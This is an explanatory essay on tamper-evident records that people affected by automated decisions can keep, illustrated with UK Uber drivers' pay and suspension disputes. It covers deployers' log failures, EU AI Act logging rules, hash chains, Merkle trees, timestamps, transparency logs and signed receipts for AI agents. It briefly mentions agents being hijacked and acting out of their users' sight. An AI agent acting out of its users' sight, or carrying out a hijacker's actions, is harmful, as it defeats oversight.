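# Records kept by the people AI decisions affect, as a check on the organisations that deploy AI

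## Who holds the record of an automated decision

When an organisation uses software to set pay, refuse an insurance claim, close an account or advise a customer, the software usually logs the data it received, the result it produced and the time. The organisation keeps this log on its own machines, while the person affected has a message on a phone or a figure on a payslip. If they later disagree about what happened, the organisation holds the only detailed record. One proposal is that people hold their own records, which they make themselves or obtain by legal right, and which nobody can change without detection. What these records could add depends first on what the organisation's log contains and how it can fail.

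An organisation that uses an AI or other automated system on people is the system's *deployer*, whether or not it built the system. Anyone the output affects is an *affected party*. In a ride-hailing service, the passenger is a user and the driver is a worker. A cyclist hit by the car is a third party who never opened the app, but their injury claim may depend on the platform's data about the car's location.

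### One driver, four decisions

Uber drivers in the United Kingdom have documented this imbalance in some detail, in court and with researchers. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed data that 258 drivers had obtained from the company with the help of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Uber has not disclosed every factor in its pricing, so outsiders cannot say how much of the software is machine learning and how much is ordinary code, but Uber holds the log in either case. A composite driver based on these sources gets a trip, a payment, a rating and finally a suspension.

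When a passenger requests a car, Uber's software picks a driver. The app shows that driver one offer, but not who else was nearby or why the software chose as it did. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary, drivers who sued in Amsterdam wanted information about Uber's "batched matching", which pairs a group of waiting passengers with a group of drivers instead of handling each request alone.

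Uber drivers' pay used to be easier to check. Uber took a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers could calculate the fare from their fee. At a 25% cut, a £12 fee meant a £16 fare. Early in 2023 the company introduced dynamic pricing in London, which varies the passenger's price and the driver's fee independently from trip to trip. A £12 fee may now come from a £16 fare or a £24 fare, a cut of 25% or 50%. The app does not show drivers the fare, and Uber bars them from asking passengers what they paid. Since December 2024 drivers have seen a weekly average of Uber's cut, but not the cut on each trip. Binns and colleagues found cuts as high as 50% on some trips.

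The passenger then rates the driver, who sees an average. How Uber calculates that average was also at issue in the Amsterdam case. Finally, the driver receives a notice that Uber has deactivated the account for fraud. WageIndicator also summarises a second ruling from the same day, on drivers who had received such notices without any personal contact and lost a large part of their income. A platform may hold much more data than such a notice shows. According to WageIndicator, drivers for Ola, a rival service, went to court to obtain a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile".

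| Step | What the platform can hold | What the driver sees | What the driver could record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Times, locations, the other available drivers, any score behind the match | One offer | A screenshot, and the time spent waiting |
| Pay | The passenger's fare, the driver's fee, the pricing inputs | The fee, and a weekly average of the platform's cut | Fee, distance and duration of every trip |
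| Rating | Each score and the trip it belongs to | An average | Movements in the average after each shift |
| Suspension | The signals behind the fraud finding, notes of any human review | A notice | The notice, messages to support, the phone's own location history |

Outsiders have confirmed only part of what the platform holds. The files that drivers obtained show that it holds trip times and the split of the fare. Other entries are inferred from what such a system has to process to work, or from what drivers asked the courts to order.

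The screenshots and location history are *own records*, which the affected party makes and stores. The files from Uber are an *obtained copy*, data that the deployer made and handed over, in this case after an access request (a legal demand for the personal data an organisation holds about the person asking). An own record does not depend on the deployer's honesty, but it covers only what the affected party can see. An obtained copy can include data from the deployer's internal systems, but the deployer designed the fields, ran the export and decided what to include. It also takes work to interpret. A typical reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them data tables from different internal systems. Binns and colleagues used Uber's guidance document to find the important fields, then checked their reading against weekly earnings reports and what drivers remembered and understood.

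### How the deployer's record fails

The simplest failure is that nobody made the record, often without any bad intent. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who design or run a system do not think to record something that later matters. They distinguish this from intentional opacity, in which a company conceals details for commercial reasons.

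*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. 87% said their organisation records information about its system automatically. Only 15% thought it was failing to record something it should, but 16% reported problems in the existing records, including missing details and inconsistencies between systems that nobody could reconcile. The respondents came from an online panel, described their own employers, and mostly had five years' experience or less. The figures show that gaps occur in ordinary organisations, but they are a poor guide to how often the gap is in the entry a suspended driver needs.

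Organisations may delete records routinely, because storage costs money and data protection law pushes them to discard personal data they no longer need. A deployer that deletes its matching logs every few months may destroy a driver's best evidence before the driver knows there is a dispute. Deleting the logs after receiving a complaint is quite different, but the driver finds them missing either way.

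Records can also change innocently, as when a later correction or a move to a new database overwrites the original value. Dishonest alteration need not come from management. One of Chappidi et al.'s respondents described coworkers "performing mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversing the changes after the audit. Nearly a quarter of respondents said that staff had resisted or evaded record-keeping. A company can therefore rely in good faith on a log that its own employees have falsified.

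In selective disclosure, the record exists but the affected party receives only part of it. WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary reports that in the first round of the Amsterdam litigation, Uber supplied some digital files, which the drivers said gave too little insight into what the company processed. On appeal in 2023, the court held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. A deployer may have decent reasons to hold something back, such as a passenger's privacy. It may also supply so much material that the relevant part is hard to find. Cobbe and colleagues describe a "strategic" version of this, in which the organisation makes the information inaccessible on purpose, and an "inadvertent" one, in which it never considered what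 the reader would need. Someone who receives forty-odd disorganised files could not tell from them which had happened.

The hardest failure to see is when a record exists, is unaltered and is fully disclosed, but contains only what the deployer wanted to know. Working time is the clearest example. Uber pays for the journey to the pickup and the trip itself, but in 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that working time also includes the time a driver is logged in and available for a request. A table of "hours worked" can be accurate by Uber's definition and still be useless to a driver claiming the minimum wage under the tribunal's. Philip Agre, a theorist of computing whose work Chappidi and colleagues draw on, made the general point in the 1990s that computers store representations of an activity, and people choose beforehand what to represent. This fits the most common reason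 respondents gave for keeping records, which was to monitor or improve the system's performance (74%). Sometimes the missing information can be worked out from the record, as when researchers found enough detail in Uber's files to calculate pay per hour under both definitions.

An affected party usually cannot tell from a gap in the record whether the cause was an innocent failure or dishonesty, and loses as much either way. Better design and clearer duties to log should reduce innocent failures, but they do little against someone who controls the log and wants it to be wrong. A record outside the deployer's control is worth the effort mainly in cases of dishonesty.

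### From reviewable decisions to the EU AI Act

Proposals to fix this have mostly tried to improve the deployer's own record. An influential early example is a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues, which draws on English administrative law. A court reviewing a public decision under that law generally asks whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. Cobbe and colleagues proposed making automated decision-making *reviewable* in a similar way, with targeted records at every stage: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it, and investigating it afterwards. They insisted that records of use should capture what actually happens, because practice drifts away from the written procedure. They also warned that incomplete records could mislead a reviewer about where the problem lies. The organisation still writes and keeps all the records, and the researchers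 left the means of verifying them, which they considered important, to further research.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned part of this thinking into law for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in employment (Annex III). Three of the Act's articles deal with logs.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, which carries the wording and its current dates, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor operation. Helping an affected person contest a decision is not among them. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, and not for other systems, such as software that suspends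 a driver. Logs of remote biometric identification must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* explains that the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the period must suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can override the six-month minimum. A platform that builds its own matching software and uses it on drivers is both provider and deployer. Disputes can last much longer than six months. The Uber drivers' data access case took more than two years to get from its first ruling to its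 appeal.

None of this applies yet. An amending law, the "AI omnibus", came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in technical standards and in preparation by national authorities. The digital rights network EDRi objects in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that legislators weakened the act before its key safeguards had begun to apply. The omnibus did not change the three logging articles. A rule on older systems may matter more than the delay. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act covers a high-risk system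 already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A suspension tool launched in 2025 and left largely unchanged could stay outside the logging duties indefinitely.

Where the duties apply, the provider and the deployer can read the logs they control. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 21, a national authority can obtain the provider's logs on a reasoned request but must keep them confidential. Deployers must also cooperate with authorities. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, must now request documents through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices the act. Under Article 26, the driver is entitled only to notice. An employer must tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them,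 and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them. Anyone who wants the log's contents has to try the separate rights of access and explanation.

Even a regulator who reads the log may not learn why a decision went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging concentrates on inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, while many serious failures come from how people delegated to the system or supervised it. In the Amsterdam appeal, Uber argued that humans had been involved, but the court found their reviews to be only a symbolic act, Eurofound reports. A log entry with a reviewer's name and a time would look the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the case or two seconds.

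### Integrity, authenticity and completeness

A record has *integrity* if it has not changed since a stated time, *authenticity* if it comes from its supposed source, and *completeness* if it leaves out nothing relevant. These properties are independent, and people who call a record "reliable" often mean one of them when they need another.

Suppose an Uber driver took a screenshot of an offer at £12, and a year later an access request produces a table showing £10.50 for that trip. The integrity of both records is in doubt, because the driver could have edited the image and Uber could have changed the row, perhaps for a legitimate reason such as a shorter route. Integrity means only that a record has not changed since a stated time. If someone entered the wrong fee at nine o'clock and sealed the table at ten, the table would have integrity from ten onwards but still be wrong.

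The copy obtained from Uber is easier to authenticate than the screenshot. Uber would find it hard to disown files it sent, but anyone can mock up an image of an app, and nothing in an ordinary picture file ties it to Uber's servers. Cryptographic methods can make any later change to a record detectable, and a digital signature can tie the record to a source.

The dispute over the suspension depends on whether the records are complete, which is hard for either side to show. Uber's files might all be genuine and unchanged, yet omit the signals behind the fraud finding because nobody exported the table that holds them. The driver's folder is also incomplete if it contains only the trips that support the complaint. Comparing the two can expose a gap, such as a trip that appears in the driver's log but not in Uber's table. One of the records must then be wrong, but the comparison does not show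 which. Even agreement on every trip would provide no information about fields the driver never saw. Drivers can ask for a fraud probability score by name, as Ola's drivers did, only if they already know that the platform keeps one.

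## How a record is made tamper-evident

A record is *tamper-evident* if anyone who checks it can detect a later change. A driver can still edit a screenshot, and a platform can still edit its table, but the edited version fails the check. The method is to compute a short fingerprint of each record and give it to someone other than the record's keeper. Computing the fingerprints is easy. It is harder to hand them over early enough and to show that the keeper has not prepared a second version of the records.

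### Hashes and hash chains

A *hash function* is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called the file's *hash*. SHA-256, which is very common, always gives 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 characters, whether the input is a text message or a film. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the input gives a hash that looks unrelated. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but if a full stop is added to the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. Trying files until one matches would take about 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits.

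A driver can text a friend the hash of a screenshot on Monday and show them the file on Friday. The friend then hashes the file and compares the two strings. If they match, the driver already had this exact file on Monday. The hash changes if the phone re-saves the picture at lower quality or a messaging app strips out the location data, even though the picture looks the same. The driver therefore has to keep the original file, and a failed match does not prove that the driver cheated.

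The friend could not have worked out the picture from its hash, but short records are easier to guess. A fee between £0 and £100 has about 10,000 possible values, and anyone can hash them all to see which one matches. The usual fix is to add a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keep that number with the record.

A driver makes new records every shift, and a *hash chain* ties them together. Let r_i be the i-th record, H the hash function and || the joining of two pieces of data end to end. Then each record's hash is

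`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)`

where h_0 is an agreed starting value. Monday's hash, h_1, covers Monday's record. Tuesday's hash covers Tuesday's record and h_1, and so covers Monday's record as well. The latest hash, the *head*, depends on every record and on their order. If the driver changes Monday's fee on Friday, h_1 comes out differently, and so does every hash after it.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a chain of this kind, built for logging AI-assisted work in fields such as auditing. In each of 2,000 trials, the test program edited an entry, swapped two, deleted one or inserted a forgery, and the check detected the tampering every time. As Nakrani points out, this follows from the chain's design, so the trials test the code more than the idea. Even if a forger links an inserted entry correctly to the one before it, the next genuine entry still contains the hash of the entry that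 originally preceded it, so the hashes don't match. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

The test program altered one part of the chain and left the other hashes as they were. A keeper who controls the whole file can change Monday's fee and then recompute every hash up to the head, which would take about four seconds for 100,000 entries at the speeds Nakrani measured. The new chain passes every internal check, so the change can be detected only if someone outside has a copy of the old head. How well hash-chained logs protect against tampering by the deployer therefore depends on who else holds the heads.

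Publishing the head of the chain, its most recent hash, makes later changes to the earlier records detectable. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces linked hashes back to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed them in the early 1990s as a way of dating documents. From 1995 Surety, the company they founded, printed a weekly hash in *The New York Times*. If anyone later rewrote the records that a printed hash covered, the chain would no longer match the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

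A keeper can still rewrite any entry made since the last publication. A company that publishes the head of its chain every night has until midnight to change that day's entries, and one that publishes quarterly has up to three months. A keeper can also leave an event out before sealing the chain.

### Timestamps

A driver with one screenshot can use a time-stamping authority, a service that certifies the date of a hash, instead of buying newspaper space. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The driver's phone hashes the file and sends only the hash. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, and signs the result with a key that it uses for nothing else. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and that anyone can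 check with the matching public key. The driver checks the signed result, called a *token*, and stores it with the file.

The authority never sees the picture, only its hash. The standard bars it from examining the hash beyond checking its length, and from naming the requester in the token. The driver still has to trust the authority's clock and its control of the signing key, because a dishonest authority, or someone who stole the key, could backdate a token.

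OpenTimestamps, a free service, reduces the need to trust one organisation. It collects hashes from many users, combines them into one and writes that hash into a transaction on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. To backdate an entry, a forger would have to redo the computing work behind every later block of the ledger. Confirmation can take hours, and the time on a Bitcoin block can be wrong by an hour or more, whereas an RFC 3161 token gives the time to the second or better and can include its margin of error. The lower precision of OpenTimestamps rarely matters when the dispute is about whether a screenshot is months older than a complaint.

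Both kinds of stamp show only the latest time at which the screenshot could have been made. It existed by 9:04 on 3 March, but it might be years older. The driver can also set an earliest date by including something nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of that morning's newest Bitcoin block. Fee disputes seldom need this, because the usual accusation is that the driver made up the screenshot afterwards.

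### Eight screenshots and one root

A driver with thousands of files will not want a separate token for each. Stamping the head of a chain covers them all, but proving that one record belongs to the chain means supplying every later record too. With a *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, the driver can stamp all the files at once and give a short proof that any one of them was included.

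Suppose the driver saves eight screenshots in a week, s1 to s8. The driver's software hashes each one to get L1 to L8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash remains, called the *root*.

```
                  R
            /           \
          E               F
        /   \           /   \
       A     B         C     D
      / \   / \       / \   / \
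    L1  L2 L3  L4   L5  L6 L7  L8
```

A is the hash of L1 and L2 joined, E is the hash of A and B joined, and R is the root. The driver publishes R, gets a timestamp for it, and keeps the screenshots private.

Six months later there is a dispute over s3, which shows an offer at £12. The driver hands over s3 and three other hashes: L4, A and F. These are the *siblings*, the neighbours that s3's branch meets at each level on the way up. Whoever checks the proof calculates:

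```
L3 = H(s3)
B  = H(L3 || L4)
E  = H(A || B)
R  = H(E || F)
```

If the last line equals the published root, s3 was among the records under that root. The checker can confirm this without seeing the other seven screenshots.

Working systems add a safeguard. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which describes a public log of website certificates, specifies one marker to put in front of a record before hashing it and a different marker for a joined pair. Without the markers, a cheat could present A and B joined together as a file and appear to prove that the driver had saved it.

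The proof stays short because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. A proof for one of eight records (2^3) needs three sibling hashes, one for a million records (about 2^20) needs about twenty, and one for a billion (about 2^30) needs about thirty. Twenty SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that seals AI decision records in signed trees. On an Apple M4 Pro, sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking the proof for one took about four microseconds.

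If the driver edits s3 so that the offer reads £15, L3 changes, and so do B, E and the root, which no longer matches the one the driver published. The checker can detect this without the original picture. The driver could supply false siblings to hide the edit, but would have to find values that lead to the published root, which is as infeasible as finding a second file that matches a given hash.

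The edit can also make the other records fail verification. If the driver rebuilds the tree from the altered folder, the proof for s4 will contain the wrong L3, the proofs for s1 and s2 the wrong B, and the proofs for s5 to s8 the wrong E. All eight records then fail. If the driver had saved the original hashes alongside the files, only s3 would fail. The same applies if a disk error damages one file.

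### Transparency logs and witnesses

The published root stops the driver from changing a screenshot unnoticed. In many disputes, the driver also needs assurance that the deployer can't change its table unnoticed. The closest working model is Certificate Transparency, which deals with a similar imbalance between website owners and the companies that vouch for them.

A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has issued it a certificate. If that authority makes a mistake or loses control of its systems, a criminal can obtain a certificate for a bank's website, and the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public *transparency logs*, where anyone can see new entries and nobody can change or remove one unnoticed. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and the holder can later demand proof that the certificate is in the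 log. Chrome and Safari refuse certificates that lack such timestamps. The bank, or a service it hires, watches the logs for certificates in the bank's name. Laurie and colleagues explain that a log lets the people named in a bad certificate find out about it, but does not stop it from being issued.

A log's Merkle tree keeps growing, and its operator has to show that each new version contains the old one. Suppose the eight screenshots are the first eight entries in a log, and eight more follow. If the root of the new half is G, the root of all sixteen is H(R || G). Anyone who kept R can ask for G, calculate the new root and confirm that the first eight entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Laurie and colleagues call this a *consistency proof*. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

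A dishonest log operator could keep two lists, showing the bank one without the criminal's certificate and the victim's browser one that includes it. Each list would pass its own consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedies outside their specification.

One remedy is to use independent *witnesses*, each of which stores the last root it saw from a log. When the log presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof holds. Users then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. With n witnesses and a requirement of k signatures, an operator who wants two conflicting roots accepted needs at least 2k − n witnesses to sign both. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, at least three witnesses would have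 to cheat or fail. If users required only two signatures, the operator could show one list to two witnesses and the other list to two more, without any witness doing anything wrong.

A ride-hailing platform could use the same design by logging the hash of each trip record on the day of the trip and giving the driver a copy of the record. If the fee in the platform's table later changed from £12 to £10.50, the row would no longer match the logged hash. The EU AI Act's logging articles do not require anything like this.

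A bank can search a certificate log for its own name, but a platform cannot publish trip records in readable form because they are private. If it publishes only hashes, drivers can check the records they hold but cannot discover records they have never received, such as a fraud score. They also would not notice if the platform had logged nothing at all. Beshane similarly concedes that, without an outside witness, the prototype's signed trees do not rule out a forked history or requests that the operator dropped before sealing.

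### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof for s3 and a sound timestamp on the root establish that this exact file existed by a certain time, but not that the app really showed £12, that the driver took the screenshot, or that there were only eight. Anyone with a copy of the file could have had it stamped. If the driver signs the hash first, the signature ties the file to a key, but someone still has to show whose key it is.

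Seyedkazemi Ardebili's results for NovaFabric show that a sealed record can be incomplete. NovaFabric records what AI agents do and seals each run with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. It rejected all three kinds of tampering in the tests. Across ten test scenarios, however, the records covered only about 65% of the kinds of evidence they were meant to contain, because the software did not yet capture some types of event. A run with those gaps could still pass the tamper check. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record, and no later check will detect it.

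A driver can do much the same with a screenshot, by changing £10.50 to £12 in an image editor and having the result stamped a minute later. Hashing cannot prevent this, but a timestamp limits what a forger could have known when making the change. If a driver stamps every offer on the day it arrives and a dispute comes eight months later, they would have had to falsify the right offer before anyone knew it would matter. The false fee would also have to be consistent with the weekly earnings report and the bank payments. The timestamp adds little as evidence if the driver stamps only a single screenshot on the day of the complaint.

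A timestamp alone cannot expose or stop someone who records inflated fares from the first day, planning to make a claim later. Other people's records might expose the forgery, and the platform's signature on each offer would prevent it.

A driver can also have conflicting versions of the same record stamped. For example, on the evening of a trip, they could make three copies of the offer screen, showing £12, £14 and £16, and have all three stamped. In a dispute, they could produce the most useful copy and delete the others. A time-stamping authority that follows the standard can't detect this, because it isn't allowed to examine the hashes. Its tokens don't name the driver either, so nobody can search for the other copies later. Merkle trees make this easier, because one stamp can cover many files. A driver with eight trips and two possible fares for each can put sixteen files under one root,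 have it stamped once, and later reveal one file per trip, choosing from 256 versions of the week.

The defence is to decide in advance which series of records counts and to give each event one place in it. The driver numbers the records by trip, chains them, and each week sends the chain's head and the number of records to someone who will keep them, such as a union or the platform. A second version of a trip then needs either an extra place, which an opponent can find by asking for the whole series, or a separate series, whose head the recipient never received. Beshane's prototype applies a similar rule to the deployer. It rejects a request that reuses an old identifier with new content, and on restarting it refuses a log with a gap in its numbering.

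The defence reduces the driver's privacy. The tree let them reveal one screenshot and hide seven, but an opponent who suspects a second version has good reason to ask for all eight. A driver could also defeat it by registering one series with a union and another with a friend and choosing between them later, unless both sides agreed beforehand which one counts. Numbering the records also doesn't reveal a trip that the driver never recorded. Using the platform's own trip numbers helps if they run in sequence for each driver. Otherwise the driver can make one entry for every calendar day, including days off, so that a missing day is visible.

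### Keeping a proof valid for decades

A pay claim may be over in a few years, but a dispute about a pension or an industrial disease can start decades after the work. In that time, signing keys leak, authorities close and researchers find better attacks. Anyone who learns to forge an authority's signatures can produce tokens with any date. The genuine tokens then lose their value as evidence, because nobody can tell them from forgeries.

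Hash functions can also become less secure over time. Adams and colleagues use SHA-1 and MD5 as examples, and both were common in 2001. Researchers have since produced *collisions* for both, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. Collisions mainly help a dishonest keeper, who can prepare two matching files, have one hash stamped, and later reveal either file, with no spare tokens to hide. Altering a record that someone else stamped honestly is much harder, because the forger has to match an existing hash. Nobody has publicly done that, even for MD5.

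The remedy is to stamp the record again before the old method fails. Suppose a driver has a folder stamped in 2026 and receives a token, T1. In 2027 they join the folder and T1, hash the result and get a second token, T2, from an authority that uses a newer signature method. In 2045, when that method starts to look weak, they get a third token, T3, for the folder, T1 and T2 together. Someone checking in 2050 verifies T3 with methods that are still sound, which shows that T2 existed in 2045. Nobody could yet forge T2 then, so its 2027 date can be trusted. T1 therefore existed in 2027, when nobody could forge it either, so the folder existed in 2026.

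Each time the driver renews, the new token has to cover the folder as well as the last token, because T1 refers to the folder only by its old hash. If that hash function fails, someone could swap in a different folder. The driver also has to renew before T1's signature can be forged. If forging it becomes possible in 2030 and the driver waits until 2031, the new token shows only that T1 existed in 2031, when anyone could have made it.

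The current reason to renew old tokens is a joint statement of 5 December 2026. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but are moving their own systems to newer *post-quantum* algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a signature made in 2015 with an affected algorithm is no safer than one made last week.

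The affected algorithms have to be inferred. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the same move, and listed algorithms to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie the common signature schemes P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda thinks that RSA, an older method, and a larger curve called P-384 may do as stopgaps. The security researcher Steve Bellovin reads the advisory much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and stresses that the actual risk is unknown.

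The list that Valsorda quotes covers signatures and key exchange but no hash functions. On the public evidence, hash chains, Merkle trees and roots printed in newspapers are as sound as before. The signatures on timestamp tokens and log roots, and those from witnesses, are exposed. Beshane's prototype, for example, signs its receipts and trees with Ed25519. A driver with RFC 3161 tokens should find out which signature method the authority used, and renew any that rely on 256-bit curves first. An OpenTimestamps proof depends on hashes and on Bitcoin's public ledger. But Bitcoin payments use a 256-bit curve, so a practical attack could damage the currency whose miners secure the ledger.

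There is probably time to do this. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes three US agencies that found no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests that this wording could still fit an attack that works but that few organisations can afford. If so, a large company could forge a timestamp token before a driver could, and the timestamps on deployers' own logs would be the first to doubt.

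Renewal takes little work because one tree can cover all the records. A union could put all its members' old files and tokens under a single root once a year and have that root stamped. With a million files, each member would need to keep only about twenty more hashes per file.

Newer algorithms may weaken too. The US standards agency NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster. But in July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. A careful keeper would stamp the same root in two ways, with a token that has a post-quantum signature and with an entry in a public ledger that depends on hashes, so a forger would have to defeat both.

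## Receipts and provenance tools

Even if a driver timestamps a screenshot on the evening of a trip, Uber can deny that its app displayed the offer shown. A *receipt* is a statement of what happened in an interaction, digitally signed by a party that took part in it or saw it. If the right party signs it, a receipt can tie the offer to Uber.

### How a digital signature works

To sign a file, the signer's software hashes it and applies the private key to the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the file and the public key.

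RSA, one of the oldest schemes, does this by raising numbers to powers and keeping the remainder. Take a toy key built from the primes 3 and 11. The public key is their product, 33, and the exponent 3. The private key is the exponent 7. If the hash of a fare offer is 5, the signer and the checker calculate:

```
signature:  5^7  mod 33 = 14
check:      14^3 mod 33 = 5
```

The checker compares the 5 with the hash of the offer in front of them. If the driver has edited the fee, the hashes differ and the check fails. A forger needs the two primes to work out the private exponent. 33 is easy to factor, but the product in a modern 2,048-bit key has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a number that large.

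A digital signature links a file to a key, but a separate system has to establish which company holds that key. Websites use certificates, email uses the public directory of internet domain names (DNS), and some receipt proposals use a list published by a trusted body. If that list assigns a key to the wrong company, a valid signature will be attributed to the wrong signer.

When all this works, the signer cannot credibly deny making the statement, a property cryptographers call *non-repudiation*. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Its definition requires a record that binds together the agent's identity, the action's inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence. The definition covers only types of action chosen beforehand, so a system can meet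 it without recording any others.

### Who holds the signing key

A driver's signature on the screenshot shows who vouches for it but not where the offer came from. If Uber signed each offer as it sent it, the driver could prove to anyone that Uber had offered £12.

Agents complicate this because the dispute may be about what the software did somewhere else. Suppose a user asks a personal agent to buy walking boots. The company that runs the agent, its *operator*, is the deployer, and it could sign an inaccurate log. The shop that took the order has its own view of what the agent did, and an independent witness might too.

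| Who holds the key | Lie it exposes | Lie it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Someone else alters their record, or they later disown it | They invented the content before signing |
| Deployer | It later denies or changes what it signed, or the affected party edits their copy | It signed a false statement, or left something out |
| Service on the other end | The agent or its operator invents or misreports a call to that service | The service lies, or the agent acted elsewhere |
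| Independent witness | Either side misstates what the witness saw | Anything out of the witness's sight, or a witness who colludes |

Most records of agents today come from their operators. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven tools for tracing agents in June 2026 and found none that made its stored traces tamper-evident. Some newer designs do better. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) describes a security layer that intercepts each action before it happens, allows or blocks it, and writes a tamper-evident receipt. This protects an operator whose agent has been hijacked, but does little for a user who distrusts the operator, because the layer runs in the operator's systems.

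### Sello: the service signs

Sello, which Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes, gives the signing key to the service that the agent calls. In the boot purchase it would work like this:

1. The user creates a pair of encryption keys. The agent carries a token, a signed permission that it presents to each service, and the token contains the user's public encryption key. The agent cannot swap in another key without invalidating the token's signature.
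2. The agent sends the shop an order. The shop checks the token and accepts or refuses the order.
3. The shop writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, a hash of what the agent sent and a hash of what the shop returned. It encrypts the receipt so that only the user can read it, and signs the encrypted version.
4. The shop submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
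5. The user hashes the token and asks the log for entries marked with that hash. For each one, the user's software checks the inclusion proof, looks up the shop's public key, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The operator never holds the shop's signing key, so it cannot forge or alter a receipt. A thief who steals the shop's key can put any time on a false receipt, but cannot choose when the log accepts it. Sello therefore uses the log's time to determine whether a receipt came after the shop cancelled the key.

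Signed receipts take little storage or computing time. Each is 467 bytes. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds, and a user could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. Figuera ran the tests with a simulated local log, so the times don't include the delay of contacting a real one.

The receipt contains hashes of the order and the reply, not their text, although a service may add fields of its own. If the operator produces an altered copy of the order, its hash will not match the one in the receipt. If neither the operator nor the shop produces a copy, the user learns only that the agent made a certain kind of call at a certain time and that it succeeded.

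Figuera acknowledges limits to the design. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, so the user cannot tell an idle agent from one that acted elsewhere, a problem Figuera calls suppression. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, and the only remedy offered is to compare receipts from several services involved in the same task. A log can also return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten will pass every check. Users who need the full set would have to download the whole log, use several logs, or wait for logs that can prove an answer is complete. Users also look up receipts by token, so a search would miss receipts for tokens they have never seen.

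The biggest obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. One suggested remedy is to pay a service only if it issues a receipt.

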